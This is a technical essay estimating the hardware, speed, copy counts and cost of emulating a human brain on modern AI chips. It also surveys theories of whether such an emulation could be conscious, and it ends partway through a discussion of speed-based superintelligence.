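The peak memory bandwidth of 44,000 H100s is 131 petabytes a second. But the synapses a spike reaches are scattered around memory, so the chips would achieve only 10% to 30% of that peak, or 13 to 39 petabytes a second. That is enough, though barely so at the low end. If neurons averaged five spikes a second, the top of the usual range for the cortex, the synapses would need 54 petabytes a second and the emulation would run at between a quarter and three quarters of human speed.

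The 11 petabytes also leave out the neurons. They take up little space, but the program updates them at every step. Reading and rewriting 80 bytes for each of 86 billion neurons 10,000 times a second requires moving 138 petabytes a second, more than all 44,000 chips can deliver. But a spike takes roughly a millisecond, or ten steps, to travel to another neuron and affect it. The program can therefore load a neuron's values and advance them by ten steps before writing them back, which reduces the traffic to about 14 petabytes a second.

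Gholami and colleagues recommend judging a program by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. An H100 can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Updating a synapse takes about 100 operations on 64 bytes, or 1.6 per byte, so the processor spends more than 90% of its time waiting for data. Moving data also slows language models. When Gholami and colleagues timed several models on one processor, GPT-2 was much slower than the similarly sized BERT-Base. The two did about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 had to fetch far more data because it generates text one word or word fragment at a time, while BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once.

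Chips also have to send spikes to one another. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, says that estimates often overlook this communication, and prices networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If every spike needed a separate 8-byte message for each synapse it reaches, which is close to the worst case, the whole emulation would send 1.4 petabytes a second, or about 250 gigabits a second per chip. At Andregg's price, the network would cost about $110 million. The amount of data looks manageable, but each message also takes time to arrive, and buying more capacity does little to reduce that delay.

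### Chips on sale in 2026

Chips newer than the H100 have more memory, so fewer could hold the working state. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for two of these chips, the H200 and the B300.

| Chip | Fast memory | Chips to hold 3.5 PB | Combined peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 44,000 | 131 PB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 25,000 | 119 PB/s |
| B300 | 288 GB | 12,000 | 97 PB/s |

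An owner would need far fewer B300s than H100s, but the B300s would have less total bandwidth and less spare processing. A B300 does the full-precision arithmetic an emulation needs at roughly 75 trillion operations a second, hardly faster than an H100. 12,000 B300s would therefore have only one and a half times the processing the reference case requires, compared with nearly five times for the H100s. If memory per chip keeps growing faster than this kind of processing, memory capacity will stop being the limit.

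All these counts assume the working state can fill the memory completely. A real program would also need space for its own code and for spikes in transit.

### The memory wall, and a reversal of opinion

Over the longer run, processing has improved much faster than memory. Gholami and colleagues found that the peak processing speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. The memory capacity of a single graphics chip doubled every two years.

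William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this gap in 1995 and called it the "memory wall". A program might find 80% of its data in a small memory on the processor and fetch the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, the fetches take longer than the arithmetic, and a faster processor makes no difference.

Supercomputers' memory capacity has also grown more slowly than their processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, an American machine from 2024. Processing power increased about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. Even so, El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would hold the whole working state of the reference case.

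Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory a tighter limit than processing, though researchers used to expect the opposite. The 2008 roadmap predicted that a million dollars would buy enough memory for an electrophysiological emulation by 2019, but enough processing only in 2033 at the earliest. Sandberg's 2014 model of when emulation might arrive tracks only processing, because he thought it very likely that computers would have enough storage many years before they had enough processing power.

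The memory wall explains part of this reversal. But the two sides also have different emulations in mind, as the roadmap's own figures show once they are converted into H100s:

| Level of detail | Memory | H100s for memory | H100s for processing at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 8 PB | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10 PB | 125,000 | 150 million |
| Metabolome | 1,000 PB | 12.5 million | 150 billion |
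| Proteome | 10,000 PB | 125 million | 1.5 trillion |

Sandberg's model centres on detailed electrophysiology, where processing takes about 1,200 times as many chips as memory does. He was right that processing is the bottleneck at that level of detail, and it still would be today. The 2025 report's detailed scenario reduces processing by using five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000, and event-driven simulation then removes most of what remains without shrinking the state that must be stored. Memory is therefore the bottleneck only if a fairly coarse model is good enough.

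Zanichelli and colleagues also quote an overall range from the roadmap of 5×10^15 to 1.12×10^28 bits, or 0.6 petabytes to more than a trillion petabytes. The upper figure appears to be an arithmetic error. The roadmap gives it for a model with 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12×10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. That is four times the reference case. The printed figure is exactly 10^11 times too large, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice. The roadmap does include estimates almost as large as the printed figure, but they are for tracking individual molecules.

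### One chip and a disk

Suppose the owner has a single H100 and keeps the working state on disks that can transfer 10 gigabytes a second. Each simulated second still involves moving 11 petabytes of synapse data:

1.1×10^16 bytes ÷ 10^10 bytes a second = 1.1 million seconds

That is nearly 13 days of computing for one second of thought, so the emulated engineer would experience about half a minute in a year. If processing speed were the only limit, she would experience about an hour, because one chip has 1/9,000 of the processing speed needed to run her at human speed. She might experience two hours if the entire calculation ran at half precision.

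The half-minute depends on the generous assumptions that neurons fire once a second on average and that the disks lose no time between reads. The program would also have to store each neuron's outgoing synapses together, in a run of about 40 kilobytes, because disks read data in blocks of several kilobytes. If it had to fetch a separate 4-kilobyte block for every synapse and write it back, one simulated second would take more than four years.

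The calculation also assumes that the neurons' own values are stored somewhere faster than the disks and take no extra time to fetch. These values take up 7 terabytes, so they don't fit in the H100's memory either. If they were on the same disks, the engineer would get only about 13 seconds a year, even with ten steps per visit.

More disks would help only until they filled the H100's connection to the rest of its computer, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. At that rate she could have at most about six minutes a year. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, lists high-bandwidth flash among the emerging kinds of memory that could go between fast memory and ordinary storage. An emulation could use it for the synapses of neurons that rarely fire. But an emulation running at human speed from disks like the owner's would need about 1.1 million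 disks.

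## What a requirement of consciousness adds

So far the emulated engineer has only had to think as well as the original did. Some people would also want her to be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be her. This would matter to people deciding whether to upload themselves and to people worried that an emulation might suffer.

There is no reliable test for whether a machine is conscious, and experts disagree widely. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. On some theories of consciousness, the reference machine of 44,000 H100s would be enough to run a conscious emulation, but on others no number of H100s would be.

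### Causal organisation and gradual replacement

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever material they consist of. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supports this view with a thought experiment in which tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each replacement gives the same output as the old neuron for every input, so the engineer's behaviour never changes and she keeps saying that she is conscious. By the end she has no biological neurons left. There are three possibilities for her experience:

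- It vanished suddenly at one replacement. Chalmers finds this the least plausible. The robots could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces, and then her experience would either have faded over several pieces or vanished at one of them. If it vanished at one, the robots could divide that piece too. In the end, all of her experience would have to depend on a single tiny part.
- It faded gradually. Halfway through she might see only in black and white, yet still describe colours correctly and believe that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience, with no fault in her reasoning to explain the mistake.
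- It stayed throughout, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible.

Chalmers concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. He thinks a simulation that preserves this organisation would also preserve consciousness, just as a simulated computer is still a computer. Some other properties, such as the wetness of a rainstorm, are lost in simulation.

If he is right, the reference emulation needs no extra hardware to be conscious, as long as it reproduces the relevant organisation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, including the philosopher Ned Block's that the argument begs the question, because someone who thinks biology matters will say that the engineer's experience would fade. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing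 the change. These objections weaken the argument as a proof, but opponents still have to accept that the engineer could be wrong about her own experience in a way that nobody, including her, could ever detect.

Seth also doubts that a silicon part could match a neuron perfectly. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so he thinks replacement neurons would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which would make a neuron's firing depend partly on its metabolism.

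The nitric oxide problem looks easier for a program, which could store the gas's concentration on a grid. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2×10^12 cubes 10 micrometres across. Storing 4 bytes for each cube would take about 5 terabytes, the memory of 60 H100s. Cubes 1 micrometre across would need 60,000 H100s, more than the rest of the emulation needs. Nobody knows whether the coarser grid would be good enough.

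An emulation may not have to match the brain exactly. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) considers the case where a small difference in organisation makes only a small difference to experience. If the difference in experience is at most L times the difference in organisation, an emulation whose organisation is off by less than ε has an experience off by less than Lε. This bound follows from the assumption, and nobody has measured L. If instead tiny physical differences can greatly change an experience, the program has to represent them.

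### Cheaper programs with the same abilities

Requiring consciousness affects how much hardware is needed more when an owner tries to use fewer chips. Carlsmith estimates that 15 H100s would probably be enough to match what a brain can do, but Kanai and Ma argue that consciousness also depends on the internal mechanism.

They illustrate this with a system of two binary variables, x and y. At each step x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. An "unfolded" version uses a fresh pair of components for every step, and a lookup table lists the right output for every possible history of inputs. All three machines give the same outputs. But in the original, the same component stores y at every step, and holding it fixed changes everything that follows. Neither of the other machines has such a component, so if experience depends on the feedback loop between x and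 y, only the original could have experience.

An owner short of chips wouldn't build either alternative. An unfolded emulation taking 10,000 steps a second would need 864 million sets of components to run for a day. A more tempting way to save chips is to train a much smaller neural network to give the engineer's answers, but that training wouldn't necessarily preserve the organisation of her brain. A functionalist who wants her to be conscious may therefore have to keep all 44,000 H100s, even if 15 would be enough to do her job.

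### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain shares it among many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. A system might do this with far less than a whole brain. *AI and Consciousness* recounts that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the theory, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Any computer that fits in a car has only a tiny fraction of the reference machine's computing power.

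An emulation of the engineer would include her workspace. The emulation's owner could replace her visual system, for example, with conventional software that needs less computing power. On this theory she might still be conscious, though her experience could be very different.

All this assumes that a workspace is sufficient for consciousness. Seth points out that many theories describe the likely mechanisms of consciousness in creatures that already have it, which is a weaker claim. A human workspace might depend on something else in the brain that a car lacks.

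### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is identical to a kind of physical cause-effect structure in which the whole has effects that its parts don't have separately. Under this theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on the structure of its hardware, whatever program it runs.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a basic computer simulating a small system of on-off units. The computer reproduced the system's function completely, but by the theory's measures it did not have the same experience. This result held regardless of what the simulated system did. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch suspect that a computer running a detailed brain simulation would break up into many barely integrated fragments,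 because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. If they are right, running the simulation on more H100s would presumably only increase the number of fragments.

An emulation might be conscious on different hardware. Larissa Albantakis and Tononi, in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), accept that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Each H100 in the reference case uses the same circuits for about 2 million neurons in turn. A silicon brain would probably need a separate component for every neuron and a physical connection for each of the 170 trillion synapses, so copying it would mean building another one.

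In Chalmers's thought experiment, the robots can either put silicon circuits in the engineer's head or move the processing to a computer linked to her brain by radio. Chalmers thinks the choice makes no difference to her experience. According to integrated information theory, the circuits could preserve it but the remote computer would not, and an emulation on H100s is like the remote computer.

Murray Shanahan uses variations of the replacement argument against the theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), by defenders of the theory, replies that healthy adults can check reports of consciousness against their own experience. This check would be missing for a system whose parts had been replaced, so the system's claim to be conscious would prove little.

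Kanai and Ma argue that the theory's treatment of individual circuits as a computer's relevant units is itself an outsider's choice, and that combinations of hardware variables might describe the system better. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that postulate, an emulation might be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of the circuits underneath. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted exclusion, so their reply doesn't settle whether an emulation could be conscious.

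### Metabolism and continuous dynamics

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its boundary, which a computer doesn't do. He connects this self-maintenance to perception through the idea that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals. Many of those predictions help regulate the body and keep it alive, and he thinks emotions and the sense of self arise from them.

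Different versions of this view require different hardware. On a weaker version, consciousness needs processes such as electromagnetic fields or precise timing, which suitable non-digital hardware might provide. Seth leans towards a stronger version, on which the machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based.

A more detailed simulation doesn't help with the stronger version. Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares the problem to simulating a chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that carries out photosynthesis. If consciousness depends on molecular biochemistry, digital hardware can't produce it, just as a simulated chloroplast can't photosynthesize. Simulating the engineer's brain at the metabolome level would take 150 billion H100s and still wouldn't produce the metabolism that keeps a brain alive.

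Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a different biological position in a 2025 paper. They accept that brains compute, but argue that this computation can't be separated from the brain's physical dynamics. New Savanna (2025) summarises their case: spikes occur within continuous chemical and electrical fields, processes at different scales are closely intertwined, and limits on energy shape the computation. Closer to Truth quotes them as saying that "the substrate is the algorithm". A public statement of the view in Research in Estonia (2026) calls for a search for the right kind of "computing matter". In The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, Milinkovic said that synthetic consciousness, if possible at all, would require new forms of hardware.

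The best reply is to ask what the biology contributes. Kanai and Ma want people who think a membrane or an electric field matters to experience to specify what it does, so that others can ask whether a different material could do the same. Seth's account of bodily regulation gives at least a partial answer, but he concedes that the account might be entirely wrong.

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Seth describes new measures of causal closure, which could show whether the brain has the scale separation that any emulation relies on. If the details below the level of spikes and synapses did not matter, it would be harder to argue that the brain's scales are inseparable. If they did matter, the reference case might be too coarse even for an emulation that only had to think well and did not need to be conscious.

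### Slow running and interruptions

On a single H100 with disks, the engineer needs nearly 13 days of computing for each second of thought. If functionalists are right, she would still experience an ordinary second. *Simulating space and time* (2010) describes Life, a program in which dots on a grid live and die by simple rules. A run that takes 20 minutes on one computer and two seconds on another contains the same events, so an observer inside it would notice no difference. The engineer could tell she was running slowly only by looking outside, where everything would seem to happen about a million times too fast. Her experience should also be unaffected by the speed under global workspace theory, if all that matters is which systems receive the information and in what order.

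But physical time may matter to experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this possibility among 14 challenges to digital consciousness. If so, it would be a serious problem for the engineer. At 13 days per simulated second, one simulated millisecond takes about 18 minutes, and the chip processes her neurons in batches during that time. Two neurons that fire together in the simulation might be processed several minutes apart in the real world. A faster machine would shorten these gaps without removing them.

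If the owner stops the program and saves its whole working state, the next step after the pause is exactly what it would have been without one, and a functionalist would expect the engineer to notice no gap. However, in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, Solé (2007) argues that even a temporary shutdown of brain activity permanently ends the conscious subject, because the same neural hardware can support many conscious patterns and doesn't determine which of them returns.

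For an emulation, this depends on what the owner saves. The 3.5 petabytes of working state include the current activity, so they determine what happens next. The 2-petabyte stored description contains mainly the wiring, and restarting from it would be much closer to the case Solé describes. Even an exact restart doesn't settle whether she is the same person, because, as Chalmers notes, identical twins with matching brains would still be two people.

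According to integrated information theory, the emulation on H100s has no unified experience to slow down or interrupt. A silicon brain with the right structure might have the same experience over a longer time if it ran slowly, but presumably would have none while its power was off. Hardware that had to be alive would be even harder to pause. Some cells survive freezing, but nobody could keep a living system running at a millionth of its normal speed.

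### Whether a superintelligence must be conscious

Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligent even if it feels nothing. Findlay and colleagues similarly think a computer could match human behaviour without having human experience. If they are right, the emulated engineer could become superintelligent without being conscious, but it would be doubtful whether the original engineer had survived or whether the emulation could be harmed.

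Functionalists like Chalmers dispute this for emulations because they think the organisation that produces the engineer's thoughts also produces her experience. They don't have to claim that every intelligent machine is conscious.

Seth also doubts that intelligence and consciousness can be completely separated. He thinks consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. When he was writing, AI systems were weak at things such as adapting to new situations, judging their own performance and learning from few examples, which overlap with human abilities that seem closely connected with consciousness. He also considers the possibility that some biological forms of intelligence depend on processes that silicon can't reproduce well enough.

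In that case the emulation would think worse than the engineer did, and her owner could find out by giving her difficult work. If she lacked only conscious experience, her work would be as good as the engineer's. The reference case therefore needs no separate allowance for consciousness when it is used to judge whether she could become superintelligent.

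## How fast an emulation could run, and how many copies

The reference emulation needs 44,000 H100s to hold its working state. Its thinking speed on them is measured separately, usually by the real-time factor, which is simulated time divided by elapsed time. At a factor of 1, the emulated engineer thinks at human speed, while at 1/120, a minute of thought takes two hours.

### What researchers have run so far

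The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses. BAAIWorm, the most advanced model of it, has a simulated body and reproduces the worm's basic movements, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn. The fruit fly's brain, which researchers finished mapping in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain fly models reproduce the known behaviour of certain circuits. They also note that a single graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, so hardware is hardly an obstacle for animals this small.

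Mammals are much harder to simulate. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 simulation by Kuriyama and colleagues of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, or about 62 neurons per node. At that ratio, a human brain would need 1.4 billion nodes. The results that *CerebroSim* cites from this run concern computing performance, not how well the simulation matched recordings from mice.

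Simulations with simpler neurons have reached human scale. The first two rows below come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the third comes from the 2024 simulation by Lu and colleagues, which Schons discusses.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat visual cortex | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 1/640, at one spike a second |
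| Network on Japan's K computer | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 1/2,480 |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/120 |

Lu and colleagues' model had 46 times as many neurons as the K computer's and ran about 20 times as fast. They also fitted it to measured brain activity. But it had only about 28% as many synapses as the reference case. At 1/120 of real time, a four-year engineering degree would take 480 years, so the model is far too slow for studying how a brain learns.

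Feng and colleagues ran the largest simulation of 2026, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report a computing time of a little under 50 minutes but not how much brain time the run covered, so the real-time factor is unknown. Each neuron is a simple integrate-and-fire unit. The team used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of brain, and diffusion imaging, which shows the rough course of nerve fibres, to set the odds of a connection between two blocks. They drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. As a check, they plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version and described how the patterns differed. This shows that the model can produce both kinds of activity, but not that it matches a brain.

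Random wiring also saved memory. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, the program regenerated synapses whenever it needed them and used only 21.8% of the usual memory. As in Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, this worked only because the wiring was random, so the method wouldn't help the engineer.

None of these programs emulates an individual. The human-scale models don't contain any person's wiring, and the fly models use a real fly's wiring but little other measured data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that wiring and activity data from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. So even a perfect emulation of one fly would be hard to recognise. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

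### The time available for each step

The reference emulation updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so the machine has 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed. The steps have to run in order because a neuron's next state depends on what has just happened to it.

Each of the 44,000 chips handles about 1.95 million neurons, and updating one takes 345 operations. At half precision, an H100 does about 1.3×10^14 operations a second:

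1.95×10^6 × 345 ÷ 1.3×10^14 = 5.2 microseconds

Even if the chips did no other work, the engineer could run at most 19 times faster than a human. On 20,000 chips, if someone could shrink the working state enough to fit, the same arithmetic would take about 11 microseconds and the maximum speed would be about 9 times human speed.

The chips must also compute synapses and plasticity, which bring the full load to 5.4×10^17 FLOP/s and take the time per step to 18 microseconds at full precision. Moving data is the larger problem. At human speed, the program moves 14 petabytes of neuron data and 11 petabytes of scattered synapse data per second. The machine can move the neuron data at close to its peak of 131 petabytes per second, but the synapse data at only 13 to 39 petabytes per second.

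| Work for each 0.1 ms of brain time | Time taken | Highest speed it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron arithmetic, half precision | 5.2 microseconds | 19 times human speed |
| All arithmetic, full precision | 18 microseconds | 5.5 times |
| Moving neuron and synapse data | 39 to 95 microseconds | 1.1 to 2.6 times |

A chip can calculate while it loads more data, so the slowest row determines the emulation's speed. On these figures, the reference machine runs the engineer at 1 to 2.5 times human speed.

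Even this speed may be too high. If learning depends on a calcium level at every synapse, and the program updates that level 100 times a second, each update has to read and rewrite at least 2 bytes per synapse. That adds 68 petabytes a second, which would slow the engineer to between 0.7 and 1.1 times human speed. A higher average firing rate would slow her further.

The measured performance of real simulations is also discouraging. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, and Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4×10^16, or 1.1% of it. The reference machine has to sustain about 18% of its full-precision peak to run the engineer at human speed. At 1.1%, the engineer would run at about 1/17 of human speed. The comparison is a bit unfair, since integrate-and-fire neurons need very little arithmetic for each byte fetched and five-compartment neurons need much more.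 Still, nobody has shown that a brain simulation of this size can sustain anywhere near 18% of peak.

### Exchanging spikes

The chips also have to send one another data on which neurons have fired. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a message making a single hop on LineShine's network. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts 1 microsecond, so if the chips had to exchange spikes after every step, the emulation could not reach that speed however fast the chips calculated. Messages between distant chips usually make several hops, so the maximum speed would be even lower.

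However, a spike also takes time to reach the next neuron in a real brain, and a simulation can use that delay. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes the standard method, in which computers exchange spikes only once per minimum delay. If no spike can affect a neuron on another chip in less than 1 millisecond, each chip can run ten steps between exchanges. With single-hop messages, that would raise the communication ceiling from about 93 times human speed to about 930.

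However, delays can range from several milliseconds between brain regions to perhaps a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart. If neighbouring neurons share a chip, each chip in the reference case holds a piece of brain about 3 millimetres across, and most of the very short connections stay inside it. Neurons at the edges still have close neighbours on other chips. A program could exchange spikes between those neighbours often and other spikes less often.

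CerebroSim similarly sends urgent spikes first, then uses any spare time to send spikes that aren't due until later steps. It also bundles small messages, because the average message is only 357 bytes and would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity if sent alone. These changes made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it ran with the usual communication routines.

### More chips, or different ones

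Spreading the same brain over more chips gives each chip fewer neurons and synapses to handle. Running at ten times human speed would take four to nine times as many chips, or roughly 170,000 to 410,000 H100s, given the table's range for data movement.

This assumes that adding chips keeps making the emulation faster. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, going from 4,608 to 18,432, they got 94% of the ideal speed-up. A model of half the brain scaled equally well up to 9,216 nodes. Doubling the nodes again made it only about one and a half times as fast, because each node had too little calculating to do while it waited for messages. An owner who keeps adding chips will eventually reach that point, after which the money is better spent on a second emulation.

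Neuromorphic chips might do better. On an H100, about 2 million neurons take turns on one processor. Neuromorphic chips contain physical circuits that behave like neurons, so large numbers of them can change at the same time. But these circuits are less adjustable than a program. On BrainScaleS, an analogue neuromorphic system, the hardware fixes the delay of each connection. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) tested the effect of this on one simulated network and found that replacing its distance-dependent delays with a constant 1.5 milliseconds made no significant difference to its activity.

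That is mildly encouraging, but the constant was close to the network's original average delay, and the test measured the overall pattern of firing. An emulation must also preserve one person's memories and habits, some of which could depend on exact timing. The hardware would also have to represent 170 trillion individual synapses and allow them to change as the emulation learns.

Wafer-scale chips, which use a whole disc of silicon as a single processor, avoid many of the slow data transfers between chips. Memory built into the processor is also very fast, but it takes up a lot of space, and the engineer would still need 3.5 petabytes of it.

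### Why not a million times faster

An old argument gives a far larger speed-up. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second. Both ratios are above a million, so an electronic brain should apparently think a million times faster than a biological one.

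Neurons emulated on an H100 share its circuits, whereas the argument for a millionfold speed-up compares one transistor with one neuron. Divided among 1.95 million neurons, the chip's 67 trillion operations a second come to about 34 million each, and simulating a neuron in real time takes 3.45 million. That allows a tenfold speed-up, or nearly twentyfold at half precision, not counting the computation needed for synapses. The rest of the millionfold advantage is used to simulate about 2 million neurons on one chip.

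Building a separate circuit for every neuron would recover much of that advantage, but signals would still need time to travel. At a million times human speed, a 1-millisecond delay in the brain shrinks to 1 nanosecond, during which light in a fibre covers 20 centimetres. Even connections between distant regions, with delays of perhaps 5 milliseconds, could be no more than a metre long. The table gives the maximum length at other speeds for a connection with a 1-millisecond delay in the brain.

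| Speed relative to a human | Time for the spike to arrive | Longest possible fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 millisecond | 200 km |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 2 km |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 200 m |
| 10,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 20 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 20 cm |

These lengths assume that the switches and processors take no time. Better software can't lengthen them, and adding chips makes the problem worse because the machine gets bigger. A machine the size of a data centre therefore can't go much beyond 1,000 times human speed while keeping the brain's own delays. To reach a million times human speed, the whole emulation would have to fit into a space not much larger than a head.

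The first row also matters for owners with chips in several places. A signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel by fibre between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, which is too slow for many of the brain's connections even at human speed. A single emulation therefore has to run at one site, or at sites close together. Separate copies can run far apart, because each is a complete mind and they need to exchange only what people would say to each other.

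### How many copies the world could hold

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. At 44,000 H100s per emulation, that is enough for about 450 emulations. Not all of those chips were running yet. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation, enough for about 360 emulations. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million, enough for about 270. Running that many emulations would have taken every working AI chip in the world.

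According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the stock's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for nearly 1,200 emulations.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit arithmetic, but the reference emulation needs 44,000 chips for their memory. An H200 counts as one unit because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, yet it holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80. If all 20 million units were H200s, they could hold about 800 emulations. The total number of units is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips are typically good to within a factor of about 1.5 either way. The estimate therefore can't be much more precise than a few hundred emulations at the end of 2025.

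No single owner has access to the whole stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of the five leading AI developers was using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 44,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 36 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 23 |
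| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 14 |

A single site could hold fewer, but that number is also rising quickly. The largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. The first figure is enough for one emulation and the second for six. SpaceXAI wants to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million, enough for 31 emulations. The owner of such a site could run 31 emulated engineers at roughly human speed, or one at perhaps 30 to 80 times human speed. The higher speed assumes that the chips work together as well at that scale as they do in the reference case, but the results from LineShine suggest that they wouldn't.

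Copying an emulation would be much easier than obtaining a second set of 44,000 chips to run the copy on. Each chip would need to send at most 80 gigabytes, which would take about three seconds at 250 gigabits per second, the speed per chip that the emulation's own network might need anyway.

### What it costs to run one

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 44,000 of them costs $88,000 an hour, or about $770 million a year. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips has risen by around 30% in 2026. At 30% more than $2 each, the same 44,000 chips would cost about $114,000 an hour.

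An hour of the engineer's thought would cost about $34,000 if she ran at 2.6 times human speed, and about $126,000 at 0.7 times. Both figures are hundreds of times an engineer's hourly pay. Running all 450 copies at once would cost about $40 million an hour at the same rental prices, which would be unlikely to hold if one customer rented every AI chip in the world.

Buying the chips makes sense only for an owner who plans to run her for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so 44,000 would cost $1.5 billion, about as much as renting them for 23 months. The purchase price excludes the building, the network and the electricity. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, or about twice that with cooling and other equipment, so the emulation would draw nearly 90 megawatts, compared with 20 watts for the original engineer's brain.

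## Whether speed and copies amount to superintelligence

Suppose the hardware is ample and nobody modifies the engineer's emulated mind. Her owner runs 1,000 copies of her at ten times human speed. Each copy lives through ten years in one calendar year, so the group does 10,000 person-years of work in that time, as much as 250 people working for 40 years each. (This would take roughly 8 to 20 times as many AI chips as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.) But none of the copies is cleverer than she was, so it isn't obvious that the group would be superintelligent.

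### The case for speed and numbers

Bostrom thinks speed alone could be enough for superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes a passage from his 2014 book in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The thesis estimate is about right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed come to four and a half years. Bostrom also says that an emulation at 10,000 times human speed could watch a teacup fall for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes less than half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes at that speed.

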